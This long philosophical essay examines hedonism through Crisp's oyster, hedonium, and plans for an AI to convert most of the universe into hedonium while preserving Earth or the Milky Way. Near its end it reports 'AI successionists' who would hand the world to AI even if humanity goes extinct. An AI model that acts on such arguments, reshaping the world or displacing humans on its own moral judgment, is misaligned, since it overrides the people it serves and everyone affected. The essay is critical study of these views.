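The philosopher Roger Crisp described such a case in 1997, in a passage that BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. As the composer Joseph Haydn, you would write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. As an oyster, you would feel only mild pleasure, like someone "floating very drunk in a warm bath". When you ask to be Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

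Suppose Haydn gets 50 units of pleasure a day and the oyster gets a tenth of a unit. The oyster needs 500 times Haydn's 77 years, or 38,500 years, to match his total, and after that its total is higher. A hedonist who adds up the pleasure in a life has to say that you would be better off as a sufficiently long-lived oyster, though many people would still rather be Haydn.

Plato also used an oyster against hedonism. In the *Philebus*, Socrates imagines a life of perfect pleasure with the mind of an oyster, which could not appreciate any of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hedonists can now easily answer this, because pleasure is a conscious experience and a creature unaware of its pleasure has none. That answer doesn't work against Crisp's oyster, which does feel its pleasure. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had already compared a magnificent human life of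 a million years with a much longer "oyster-like" one. According to *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut 2017), McTaggart accepted that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough.

John Stuart Mill, Bentham's student, held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart suggests a rough formula for Mill's view, in which the value of an experience is

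x × y × z

where x is its pleasantness and y and z are other qualities. An experience with no pleasantness has no value, however fine it is in other ways. But multiplying by quality only delays the oyster's victory. If each unit of its pleasure counted for a thousandth of one of Haydn's, it would catch up after 38.5 million years. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill let quality and quantity trade off against each other, as they do with wine, and that Mill can still answer Crisp. Any answer along these lines needs extra years to count for less and less as the oyster's life goes on.

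Kraut considers that possibility, along with the idea that an oyster's pleasures never add up because the oyster has no sense of itself as lasting through time. Kraut prefers the solution that the best human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of mild pleasure. In the same way, a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers. Kraut offers no further explanation and thinks none is needed, because our experience of both mildly pleasant tastes and the best of human life makes the judgment self-evident.

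### The case for being the oyster

Crisp did not think the case decisive against hedonism, and in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) he asks philosophers to take the theory more seriously. A blog post, *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, goes much further and calls the case for being the oyster "as overwhelming as any argument in philosophy".

The post gives Haydn 100,000 units of pleasure a day and the oyster 0.1. In a stretched version of his life, Haydn would get 100,010 units a day for his 77 years, followed by an immensely long old age with a minute amount of pleasure each day. This life seems better than his real one, because every day he had is better and all the added days are good. But its average day has extremely little pleasure. A long enough oyster's life would have a million times as much pleasure as the stretched life, both in total and on average, and would spread it more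 evenly. The post takes it as obvious that such an oyster's life is better than the stretched one. If both comparisons are right, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's real one.

One reader answered that this only shows that four plausible claims can't all be true, the fourth being that it is better to be Haydn. When claims conflict, we should give up the least plausible, which for this reader was the principle about totals and averages. The reader had been about 80% confident in it and over 90% confident in each of the others. Giving it up seems reasonable, because the stretched life still contains all of Haydn's music and friendships, and the case was meant to test whether a higher total and average of pleasure can make up for losing them.

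The post also tries to explain why we prefer Haydn's life by quoting the philosopher Michael Huemer on how badly people handle large numbers. In a joke Huemer tells, an astronomer says the sun will burn out in five billion years. A man in the audience panics, then relaxes when the astronomer repeats the figure, because he had thought it was five million. We also underestimate how much small amounts can add up to. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

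This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how many oyster years would equal Haydn's life. It is a weaker objection to Kraut, who makes no such estimate and denies that mild pleasures could ever add up to the same kind of good.

### Smart's contented sheep

Smart was a utilitarian, but he found it hard to accept that a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher. He reasoned that if it is, we should ideally use contraception to shrink the human population, keeping just enough people to look after millions of placid sheep and protect them from predators. A contented fish might then be as good as a contented sheep, and a contented beetle as good as a contented fish. "Where shall we stop?" he asked. With yayflies, the series might continue past beetles.

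Someone with a person-affecting view can refuse to create the sheep. But Smart also says that even the most avid television addict would resent the suggestion that they change places with a contented sheep. That swap involves no new beings and no large numbers, so Huemer's point about large numbers does not explain the reaction.

Hedonists usually defend the philosopher's life as more useful to others. Smart imagines two brothers, one easygoing and very contented, the other ambitious and often dissatisfied. The ambitious one may discover a cure or improve farming, which would let countless easygoing people live in comfort. So Bentham could prefer a dissatisfied Socrates to a satisfied fool because of what Socrates does for everyone else. But Smart saw that nobody would need the ambitious brother once people had perfected medicine, farming and engineering and could safely spend their evenings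 stimulating their own brains, so this defence might then fail.

A hedonist could try to explain the preference away. Smart points out that humans owe their survival to their intelligence, so it is unsurprising that they like intelligence and complexity. A sheep capable of philosophy might feel the same about grass. Elsewhere Smart explains away our disgust at sadistic pleasure on similar grounds. He imagines a universe containing a single being, who falsely believes that others are in torment and is delighted. Smart thinks this universe is better than one where the being grieves over the imaginary victims, since the delight harms nobody. He compares our disgust to the distaste for cheese we would feel if we had received an electric shock every time we tasted it as children. In our world sadists do harm, so we have learned to dislike sadistic pleasure even where it is harmless.

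Smart does not treat the preference for complex pleasures as a mistake of this kind. He thinks that basic moral principles express our attitudes, and that people who value such pleasures for their own sake have a different ultimate attitude from Bentham's. If he is right, the sheep example cannot prove hedonism false, though people can use it to find out that they are not hedonists. Smart adds that replacing people with sheep could never become a practical question, because nobody would agree to it.

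### Pleasure as a stand-in for happy lives

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people who say they want to maximise pleasure really want something else. They tend to talk about filling the future with happy lives. The two aims coincide at present because only creatures with lives feel pleasure, but advanced technology could make it possible to produce pleasure without such lives.

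A computer could simulate a man about to propose to his girlfriend, then the moment she says yes, and repeat this on a loop. That would probably take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time. Or the most efficient source of pleasure could turn out to be one excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated an astronomical number of times. The essay's author would not want a universe full of these moments, even if it contained as much pleasure as possible.

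Simulating company might also take too much computation. In an online game, 100 players who are far apart need only one connection each to the server. If they all meet, the game also has to keep 4,950 pairs of players up to date with each other. A simulated society would have a similar problem, since each person needs a mental picture of the others. A pleasure maximiser might produce more pleasure overall by simulating a huge number of people who each live alone and only have to keep track of trees and rocks, even if each was a little less happy that way.

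A hedonist who commented on the essay thinks the best future would be more attractive, with interconnected minds that have immensely rich experiences, because a mind's capacity for happiness probably grows faster than the computing power it uses. Other hedonists might hope that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness requires plans, changing beliefs or a sense of oneself through time. If so, creating pleasure would require creating something like a life.

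The essay replies that this would not rescue hedonism. Imagine a finance minister who says that gross domestic product (GDP) is what fundamentally matters. Critics describe a country where GDP rises while everyone is miserable, and the minister insists this could never happen. If the minister admits it would be wrong to pursue GDP in such a country, then GDP is not what the minister fundamentally cares about, whether or not the country could exist. In the same way, hedonists who would not want the butterflies if they were possible do not fundamentally care about pleasure alone. In another example from the essay, God promises us extra resources as long as we spend them on human lives. Maximising pleasure would then mean creating human lives, but the bargain would hardly explain why those lives were worth having.

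This is a strong argument against anyone who calls themselves a hedonist but finds the butterflies appalling. It has no force against a hedonist who would happily create them. The essay accepts this, though it finds that view absurd. A hedonist could also reply that pleasure without a life is impossible, not merely unlikely, just as water without hydrogen is impossible even though chemists had to discover that water contains it. If pleasure is by its nature a state of a creature with plans and a past, we may not need to decide what to do with pleasure that exists without one. The minister can't give this reply, because a rich and miserable country is clearly possible. But this claim about pleasure is hard to believe, because newborn babies seem to enjoy things without having plans. Even if it were true, it would not rule out the looped proposal, since the man in the loop has both memories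 and plans.

A hedonist might instead say that pleasure is valuable only as part of a life. According to the essay, this would avoid the problem, but pleasure may need to be part of a life because something else about lives is valuable, in which case pleasure is not the only good.

In another comment, Chappell was optimistic that real hedonists would be too unsure of their theory to replace happy lives with hedonium. That may be true, but it would give us a reason to trust hedonists without making their theory any more credible.

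### A hedonism that values variety

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) argues that hedonists can agree with most people about cases like these. Bramble discusses Porky, an imaginary man who spends many years enjoying himself in a pigsty, with no friends and no interesting knowledge. Most people think Porky's life is not very good for him, however long it lasts.

Bramble accepts this and gives two explanations. The first is that bodily pleasures may be less pleasurable than those of love and learning. Bodily pleasures are hard to miss because they start suddenly and have a definite location, while the pleasures of love and learning build up slowly and spread through a person's whole experience, so people easily overlook how good they feel. The second is that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes as a whole unless it feels new in some way, and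 Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive. On this view, Crisp's oyster would gain nothing from its extra millennia, nor would the man in the loop gain anything after the first proposal.

The obvious objection is that a daily cup of coffee seems good even if it always tastes the same. Bramble replies that it may not be quite the same each time, and that familiar pleasures refresh us and keep us going until new ones arrive. A similar reply is harder to make about pain. A woman who has had exactly the same headache every day for thirty years seems far worse off than one who has had it once, even apart from its effects on the rest of her life. A hedonist who thinks repeated pains count in full has to explain why repeated pleasures do not.

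Bramble's principle also does little to rule out hedonium. It concerns what is new to the individual, so a designer could satisfy it by making a new mind for every moment of bliss. To avoid this, a hedonist would have to say that identical pleasures in different minds count only once. Hedonium would then have to be varied, but it still wouldn't have to include people. The rule would also imply that if two people had exactly the same pleasure, the second person's added nothing.

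### Reactions formed in an ordinary world

Another way to defend hedonism is to argue that our reactions to such strange cases are poor evidence. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) makes this argument about Nozick's experience machine. Most of us want to stay in contact with reality, and not only because it makes us happy. Silverstein thinks we acquired this desire because deception almost always leads to suffering in ordinary life. On his account, we recoil from the machine even though deception there would do no such harm, and we would recoil even if life there were better for us.

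The same could be true of hedonium. People who do one thing endlessly are usually bored or ill, and people cut off from others are usually lonely. We have only come across pleasure in creatures that also had other needs, so it would be surprising if hedonium appealed to us.

Silverstein also argues that wanting something for its own sake does not make it good for us. If tobacco companies added a chemical to cigarettes that made nearly everyone crave smoking for its own sake, although nobody enjoyed it, the smokers might refuse a cure. Their desire still wouldn't show that smoking made their lives go better. An almost universal wish to avoid hedonium might be just as misleading about what is good for us.

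When we prefer Haydn's life, we may also be judging it by a standard other than welfare. Silverstein points out that we judge lives as beautiful, admirable or worthy of a human being, and that these judgments are hard to separate from judgments about welfare. Haydn's life could be more admirable than the oyster's without being better for the person living it. But the soul in Crisp's story is choosing for itself, and many people think they would want Haydn's life for their own sake even if nobody else ever heard the music.

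Silverstein's boldest claim is that these facts about desire support hedonism. If all our desires grew out of experiences of happiness, the simplest explanation may be that happiness is the only thing good for us. This is much less convincing, because we can't always infer what makes something good from how we came to desire it. We like sweet food because sugar helped our ancestors survive, but nobody thinks dessert is good only for its calories. Desire also doesn't always follow pleasure. In brain stimulation experiments, rats worked hard for a current that did not seem to increase their "liking" of anything.

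Hedonists who explain away their opponents' intuitions also have to consider where their own come from, since our capacity for pleasure evolved too. If we should distrust our love of knowledge because it evolved to be useful, we may have to distrust our belief in the value of pleasure as well. Crisp (2016) raises a similar objection against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, arguing that evolution casts no more doubt on concern for oneself than on concern for everyone.

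A different defence is that we cannot imagine how good hedonium would feel. A child who has known only sweets and games is a poor judge of what falling in love is worth, and we may be equally poor judges of bliss thousands of times more intense than ours. This could well be true of hedonium, but it does not help with Crisp's oyster, whose pleasure is mild and familiar. It is also no reason to think hedonium is good. Adults can remember childhood and compare it with what came later, but nobody has experienced hedonium, and a mind without memory or language could never tell us about it.

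### What introspection can show

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu tries to show that the belief in pleasure's value has a better source than rival beliefs. Sinhababu judges a way of forming beliefs by the proportion of true beliefs it produces. If 954 out of every 1,000 are true, we should be 95.4% confident in a belief formed that way, unless we know more.

1. Introspection is generally reliable about what our experiences are like. It tells us, for example, that sounds have volume.
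2. Introspection also tells us that pleasure is good.
3. No other independent source of moral beliefs is reliable.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

Sinhababu supports the third step by pointing to how much people have disagreed about morality, even about whether genocide is permissible. When societies hold contradictory beliefs, many of those beliefs must be false, so the process that produced them is unreliable. Evolution also shaped our moral thinking in ways that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if this had led them to moral truth. If Sinhababu is right, our preference for Haydn deserves very little weight.

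Introspection is less reliable than this argument may suggest. Bramble cites Eric Schwitzgebel, who describes washing the dishes and sincerely denying that he is angry, although his wife can see that he is. The philosopher Daniel Haybron points out that someone who has stopped noticing a refrigerator's whine may realise only when it goes quiet that it had been making them miserable. Bramble needs such mistakes to be common, because they help to explain why people underrate the pleasures of love and learning, whereas Sinhababu needs introspection to be trustworthy. Both could be right, since people might overlook some pleasures and still be reliable about the ones they notice. But hedonists should be careful about using the two defences together.

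A deeper difficulty is that feeling good and being good may be different properties of an experience. Analytic hedonists, who think that pleasure is good by definition, deny this. They point out that people on morphine sometimes still feel a pain but no longer mind it, which suggests that the badness of pain is itself a feeling that a drug can remove. They also think that someone who called pleasant feelings bad in every way would probably be talking about some other feeling. This makes it hard to deny that pleasure is good.

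In another argument, Sinhababu identifies goodness with pleasure. He claims that something is good if everyone capable of moral feelings ought to be pleased by it, and that a feeling is as it should be when it accurately represents its object. He reasons that pictures and quotations are accurate when they resemble what they represent, so pleasure accurately represents other pleasure. But many accurate representations do not resemble their objects. For example, someone can be right to fear a cliff, although fear does not resemble a cliff.

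Even if introspection reveals that pleasure is good, it may not reveal that nothing else is, just as a metal detector that finds a coin in a field can't show whether there is pottery there too. Sinhababu would answer that we need some reason to trust a detector of other goods, and that nobody has found one. That may justify suspending judgment about other goods, but turning the Earth into hedonium would require confidence that they are worthless.

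Kraut agrees with hedonists that only experience matters for well-being, but he thinks more than pleasure makes an experience good. Suppose you were looking forward to hearing an orchestra famous for its unique sound, and someone gave you all the pleasure of the concert without any of the music. You would be deeply disappointed. A hedonist can reply that you are disappointed only because you didn't get what you expected. Kraut thinks your disappointment shows that the quality of the sound is part of what makes hearing the orchestra good.

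The argument for hedonium also needs claims that introspection does not seem to support. If I attend to my enjoyment of a peach, I may notice that it is good, but not that it would be twice as good for two people to enjoy peaches, or that someone ought to create those people if they do not exist. Sinhababu argues for utilitarianism and rejects the person-affecting principle because no reliable process supports it. But doubts about the sources of our moral beliefs should apply equally to the principle that we ought to maximise.

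### People who welcome hedonium

Some people accept the whole argument and want hedonium. One of them, writing about what goal we should give to advanced AI, thinks that most people would want it too if they understood their own preferences. If Jack is offered a large pile of one-dollar bills or a smaller pile of hundreds, and can't see the denominations, he may take the larger pile because he assumes it is worth more. On this view, people who reject hedonium make a similar mistake. They prefer human lives and varied experiences because these usually go with happiness in our world.

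The writer tests this with a choice between ten seconds at the beach and five seconds there followed by five at a waterfall, with every moment equally enjoyable. The mixture sounds better, but perhaps only because we imagine extra excitement when the scene changes, which is already included in how enjoyable each moment is. This is a fair point about how easily we misread such cases. The writer also prefers a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss to an equally long, ordinary, fairly happy American life.

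Jack would agree that he had made a mistake, because he wanted only money. Someone who prefers the ordinary life may want friendship and knowledge as well as bliss, without having mistaken one for another. The writer also argues that a complete description of every experience leaves nothing out, so the value of a future must be the sum of the values of its moments. That does not follow, since an ordered list of notes completely describes a melody, but nobody would judge the melody by adding up a score for each note.

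### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce, in an excerpt published by Qualia Computing, suggests that hedonium doesn't appeal to people partly because they expect to lose themselves in it. He points out that hardly anyone complains that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of self during it. He asks whether anyone would want a far greater ecstasy to stop if it could go on forever.

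One reader of the essay on happy lives had learned to reach meditative states of intense physical pleasure. The reader reported that after about ten minutes the pleasure became boring, though no less intense, and that it was then tempting to go and do something less pleasant. A hedonist could reply that boredom is itself unpleasant and that a designer would remove it. But the reader's experience suggests that people don't always want as much pleasure as they can get, even when they give up nothing to get it.

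Pearce thinks that, for the foreseeable future, even strict utilitarians should try to create minds that always feel wonderful but whose happiness still rises and falls in response to events, rather than minds in uniform bliss. Suppose that people today range from −50 to 50 on some scale of feeling, and their successors from 60 to 100. A successor who touched a hot stove might drop from 90 to 60, which would make her pull her hand away although she still felt better than anyone does now. A mind fixed at 100 would feel no different with its hand on the stove. Pearce argues that intelligence depends on this sensitivity, and that beings who have it could look after themselves and their surroundings indefinitely. They might also keep most of their memories, values and preferences, which makes the prospect more appealing than hedonium.

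These are good practical reasons for a hedonist not to make hedonium yet, but they do not show that uniform bliss would be worse if someone could make it safely. Pearce himself concludes that if hedonium is technically possible, utilitarians seem obliged to work towards it even if it is thousands of years away, because they cannot ignore benefits merely for being far in the future. Hedonium might always need intelligent caretakers, but a strict utilitarian would keep only as many as it needed. If the caretakers used 1% of the available energy, the other 99% would go to hedonium.

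A hedonist could permanently prefer variable bliss to uniform bliss if it produced more pleasure, perhaps because minds inevitably adapt to a constant state. That would avoid hedonium as people usually imagine it, but only because of how minds work. Someone who would still reject uniform bliss if it produced more pleasure does not think that pleasure is all that matters.

### How much an intuition about an alien case should count

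Hedonists can argue that their theory has earned our trust in ordinary cases because it explains with a single idea why toothache is bad and why holidays, music and friendship are good. But in ordinary life pleasure usually comes with friendship, knowledge and achievement, so a theory that counts all of these as good can explain ordinary cases about as well. The theories disagree most clearly when pleasure comes alone, as it does for the oyster, and hedonists ask us to distrust our reactions to those cases. If we leave those cases out, hedonists must rely mainly on introspection and the simplicity of their theory.

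How far the recoil from hedonium should lower someone's confidence depends on how likely people would be to recoil if hedonism were true. Suppose that you are 60% confident in hedonism before you hear of hedonium, and that people would have a 95% chance of recoiling if hedonism were false. If they would be just as likely to recoil if it were true, their reaction is no evidence either way, and you should stay at 60%. If they would have only a 20% chance of recoiling, your confidence should fall to

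(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 24%

Silverstein gives a reason to put that chance high, since we learned what to value in a world where pleasure always came with other things. Kraut would put it lower, at least for the oyster, because we already know what mild pleasure is like and can judge the worth of a life containing nothing else.

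## Dividing the future between hedonium and human lives

Bostrom does not want the AI in his story to kill everyone, even if hedonism is true. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI turns almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leaves the Milky Way to humans and other animals. They could build civilisations there that last for billions of years, and perhaps develop into "beatific posthuman spirits".

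Bostrom assumes that about a hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium. If every galaxy could produce roughly the same amount of pleasure, setting one aside costs

1 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹¹

of the total. A millionaire who lost the same share of their money would be a thousandth of a cent poorer. Bostrom therefore calls the result a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)".

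Bostrom admits that total hedonic utilitarianism forbids the compromise. Anyone who prefers to keep the Milky Way for humans must sometimes be willing to do what is wrong under that theory. But he thinks such a person can still place great weight on morality.

### The pleasure forgone in one galaxy

Häggström disagrees, and imagines Bostrom writing the last bit of the AI's program, which settles whether the Milky Way becomes hedonium too. Every other galaxy becomes hedonium either way, so Häggström thinks the others have no bearing on the decision. If Bostrom spares the Milky Way, he might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings there over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. For each being living in the Milky Way, 10²¹ happier ones would never exist. If hedonism is true, Häggström argues, sparing the Milky Way would be far worse than any other immoral act in the history of our planet.

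Both descriptions of the loss are correct. If each of a hundred billion galaxies could hold 10⁴⁵ happy beings, the universe could hold 10⁵⁶. The preserve lowers that number by a hundred-billionth, or 10⁴⁵ beings.

For a total hedonic utilitarian, only the absolute number of beings forgone matters. Every galaxy except our own appears in both sums, so it cancels out when we compare them. Judging by fractions would also have odd results. If astronomers discovered that the AI could reach only ten galaxies, the preserve would take up a tenth of the total, and someone who judged by fractions should become much less willing to keep it, even though the number of beings forgone in the Milky Way would be the same.

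Fractions seem more relevant to how much someone cares about morality. Suppose a woman has a hundred billion coins, each of which could save a stranger's life, and she gives away all but one. She has let somebody die, but it would be strange to say that she places little weight on morality. On the other hand, Häggström notes that a murderer can't excuse the crime by saying that over seven billion other people are still alive. But keeping the Milky Way for humans harms nobody who exists, which would matter to most people, though not to a total hedonic utilitarian.

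Like Bostrom, Häggström would prefer to set the Milky Way aside for human lives, and he admits that it might be tempting in practice to argue that one galaxy is only a tiny fraction of the universe. He objects only that someone who believes in total hedonic utilitarianism can't keep the Milky Way and call the loss small.

### Preserving Earth and converting the rest

Baum and Owe (2022) examine this kind of compromise in more detail in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum's *Publications* page lists a later version, with Baum as sole author, in the journal *Futures* in April 2026.

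In their 2022 paper, Baum and Owe imagine a genie that will grant humanity one wish. It can do anything the laws of physics allow, but it can't do its own moral reasoning, so people have to tell it what to do with the cosmos. Baum and Owe propose that it preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life that already exists, and "radically optimize" everything else. This means rearranging matter to contain as much of some chosen value as possible. If the chosen value is pleasure, the result is hedonium. They leave open what the value should be, how large the preserve should be and what should happen inside it.

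Their main argument is that neither side would give up much. The Sun is one of at least 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way, which is one of at least 10¹¹ galaxies, so a preserve the size of the Solar System would take up at most one part in 10²² of the universe. People would lose little that they use now, since humanity has sent only five probes toward interstellar space, though they might have to give up some astronomy and future space missions.

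Shrinking the area reserved for humans does not satisfy a strict hedonist. If the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ happy beings, each of its 10¹¹ stars could support about 10³⁴ of them, which is still an enormous number to give up for one inhabited planet. Baum and Owe accept the logic of this objection. They think it is wrong to favour humans merely for being human, and they do not claim to have refuted the case for converting Earth into hedonium as well.

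They suggest that preserving something may have a value of its own, as Cohen believed. That value might outweigh anything gained by optimising Earth, with its forests, oceans and long history of life, but probably not what would be gained by optimising a dead planet. If so, the compromise would be the best possible outcome and nobody would have to regret it. A total hedonic utilitarian can't accept this argument, because it gives preservation a value that doesn't depend on pleasure.

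Other critics think that even dead planets should stay as they are, including some environmental philosophers who value natural processes wherever they occur because those processes created everything, including life. Baum and Owe reply that hardly anyone would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, so it seems clearly good to make dead planets like Earth. That is a good reason to spread forests and cities through the galaxy, but a weaker reason to spread hedonium, which may have little in common with anything we value on Earth.

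A preserve would also limit the damage if the project failed. An AI that misunderstood an instruction to maximise happiness might fill the universe with smiley faces, but Earth would survive. As Baum and Owe acknowledge, this works only if the faulty AI still stays out of the preserve. Someone who maximises expected pleasure would see almost no value in this protection. By Häggström's figures, converting the Milky Way would produce at least 10²¹ times as much pleasure as leaving it alone, so they would choose to convert it unless the chance of success was below one in 10²¹.

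Baum and Owe's political argument should appeal more to hedonists. If people disagreed about what to ask of the genie, they might go to war, and a nuclear war could end civilisation before anyone made any hedonium. A plan that lets everyone keep their home might prevent this. Giving up the Milky Way means losing a hundred-billionth of the total, so even a total hedonic utilitarian should do it if it raises the chance of getting the rest by more than about one in a hundred billion. However, a hedonist would have no reason to keep the deal once there was nobody left to bargain with.

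The beings with the most at stake could not take part in the negotiations because they would not exist yet. Baum and Owe think this limits how fair any agreement among humans could be.

They also ask what the AI should do if it discovers a better form of optimisation after converting the nearest galaxies. Replacing its earlier work would raise the same question as replacing humanity. They suggest leaving the first region as it is and using the new method further out, which would eventually surround Earth with a series of shells, each better than the last. A total hedonic utilitarian would object to this too, since on that view old hedonium has no more right to keep its atoms than humans do.

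### How theories of value rate a shared future

In another variant, different groups each receive a share of the universe to optimise as they like. The size of the share that would satisfy someone depends on whether they think value has an upper limit.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts the number of galaxies we could affect at 20 billion, fewer than Bostrom assumes. Suppose a hedonist thinks value grows in proportion to resources, without limit. If hedonium fills every galaxy but ours, the hedonist gets all but one part in 20 billion of the value of the best possible future. Someone else might agree that value grows this way, but care about friendship, knowledge and autonomy and see hedonium as worthless. For this person, the same future achieves only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, so they would have reason to demand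 half the galaxies.

Bostrom's split therefore suits a hedonist who always wants more and a humanity for whom one galaxy is enough. Many people may be easy to satisfy in this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the idea that what people want for themselves runs out quickly, while their moral aims do not. We can write a person's preferences as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. As they get richer, f levels off but g keeps rising. Someone who already had a galaxy would gain almost nothing for themselves from a second, so a hedonist could have it at little cost to them. But hedonists are not the only people with moral aims that have no natural limit. The essay mentions people who might want to build endless temples to their god.

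Other people think value itself has a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value had no limit, the gamble would be worth taking whenever the better future was more than a thousand times as good. A universe of hedonium presumably would be that good if hedonism is true. Our reluctance makes more sense if common-sense utopia already has most of the value any future could have.

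To avoid the problem about aliens, the limit would have to apply to the difference humanity makes, not to the value of the whole universe. If that limit were low, a thriving Milky Way would already come close to the best possible outcome, and 20 billion galaxies of hedonium would add almost nothing.

An attempt to make hedonium could still do great harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider theories that limit the total value of good things and subtract bad things separately. Suppose that one happy solar system gets us halfway to the limit, and that one solar system full of misery is as bad as the happy one is good. If the affectable universe has 10²² stars and the AI creates misery around one of them, it wipes out half the value that humanity could achieve. Someone who held this theory would want no hedonium at all, because it could bring almost no benefit and a tiny error would be a disaster.

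A theory can avoid this by first subtracting the bad from the good and then applying the limit to the remainder, but that leads to a different problem. If happiness and misery exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, the whole would be no better than an empty universe. Adding one happy solar system would then make it a mostly great future, even though almost everything in it would be unchanged.

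### Uncertainty about hedonism

Someone who isn't sure whether hedonism is true might see dividing the future between hedonium and human lives as a safe choice. Suppose you split your confidence equally between total hedonic utilitarianism and a theory on which only human lives have value, and one galaxy of them provides 99% of the maximum possible value. On each theory, an empty universe scores 0 and the best possible future scores 1. The numbers are invented, except for Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion galaxies.

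| Future | Score if hedonism is true | Score if only human lives matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way | 0.99999999999 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Human lives everywhere | almost 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Sharing wins easily, and it would still win if your confidence in hedonism were anywhere between about 1% and 99.999999999%.

This result depends on assuming that the best future matters equally on both theories. Suppose instead that a galaxy of human lives is worth one unit on both. By Häggström's figures, a galaxy of hedonium is then worth at least 10²¹ units if hedonism is true and nothing if it is false, so converting the Milky Way would either gain about 10²¹ units or lose one. Converting it has the higher expected value unless you put the probability of hedonism below about one in 10²¹.

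Bostrom and Häggström's disagreement recurs here as a difference between two ways of measuring a future's value. The first measures it as a fraction of the best future's value, while the second measures it in absolute amounts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to distrust the first method. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a theory that sets no upper limit on value, this made the best possible future over a billion times better. Anyone who kept that future's score at 1 would have had to give every familiar benefit, such as curing a disease, less than a billionth of its previous weight on that theory. It seems absurd that a discovery about distant galaxies should make us give less weight to what such a theory implies about medicine.

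The second method has its own problem, since it can let an extremely unlikely theory dictate what we do just because it assigns enormous values. A third method adjusts the scales so that each theory's scores are equally spread out across the options. Forethought's essay compares several methods using a choice between two plans:

- A cautious plan has a 90% chance of leading to common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 5% chance of extinction.
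- A bold plan has a 70% chance of leading to a nearly perfect future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse divide their confidence equally among three utilitarian theories, which differ in whether they limit how good or how bad a future can be. If the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on every theory, the cautious plan is much better. If the theories' scores are equally spread out, it is only slightly better. If we compare the theories in pairs, on matters where they seem to agree, the bold plan is much better.

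They draw no firm conclusion, but think the more plausible methods give theories without a limit more influence over choices like this. That would help the hedonist who wants to convert the Milky Way and, equally, someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge have unlimited value and that 20 billion galaxies of hedonium would be a colossal waste.

People this uncertain could also wait. Baum and Owe mention proposals for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully before doing anything irreversible with the cosmos. They think waiting might not produce an answer, because philosophers have studied ethics for thousands of years without agreeing.

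### Replacing humanity for reasons other than pleasure

Some people would hand the universe over to machines without wanting to fill it with pleasure. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who see AI as our rightful heir and think we should give it the world even if we go extinct. Its author, Sigal Samuel, attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended.

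Many successionists appeal to intelligence or evolution. Guillaume Verdon, founder of the effective accelerationism movement, professes faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, and wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Shapiro (2026) explains an evolutionary version of the view in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, having once held it but now rejecting it. The argument, which draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, is that most organisms can adapt only through slow genetic change and humans can also learn, but machines could redesign both their minds and their bodies.

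If an AI spread across the galaxy and solved every problem in physics but felt nothing, someone who valued intelligence for its own sake could call that a triumph, while a hedonist would say it was no better than empty space. They would also disagree about a galaxy of simple, blissful minds that understood nothing, which the hedonist would value and the other would not. Hedonists also have reason to fear a successor that wins by evolutionary competition, because it might resemble Gómez Emilsson's pure replicators, which spread without enjoying anything.

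Some successionists are closer to hedonism. Dan Faggella, who organised the symposium, compares consciousness to a flame that humanity carries and suggests that AI could carry it much further. Vox reports that Faggella hopes AI will have "experiences of bliss", but also forms of moral value that humans could never imagine. A hedonist would want the bliss but deny that any other forms of value exist.

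Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reply to anyone who would sacrifice humanity to a cosmic process that benefits nobody. It works less well against hedonists, who can say that the pleasure in hedonium is good for the minds that feel it.

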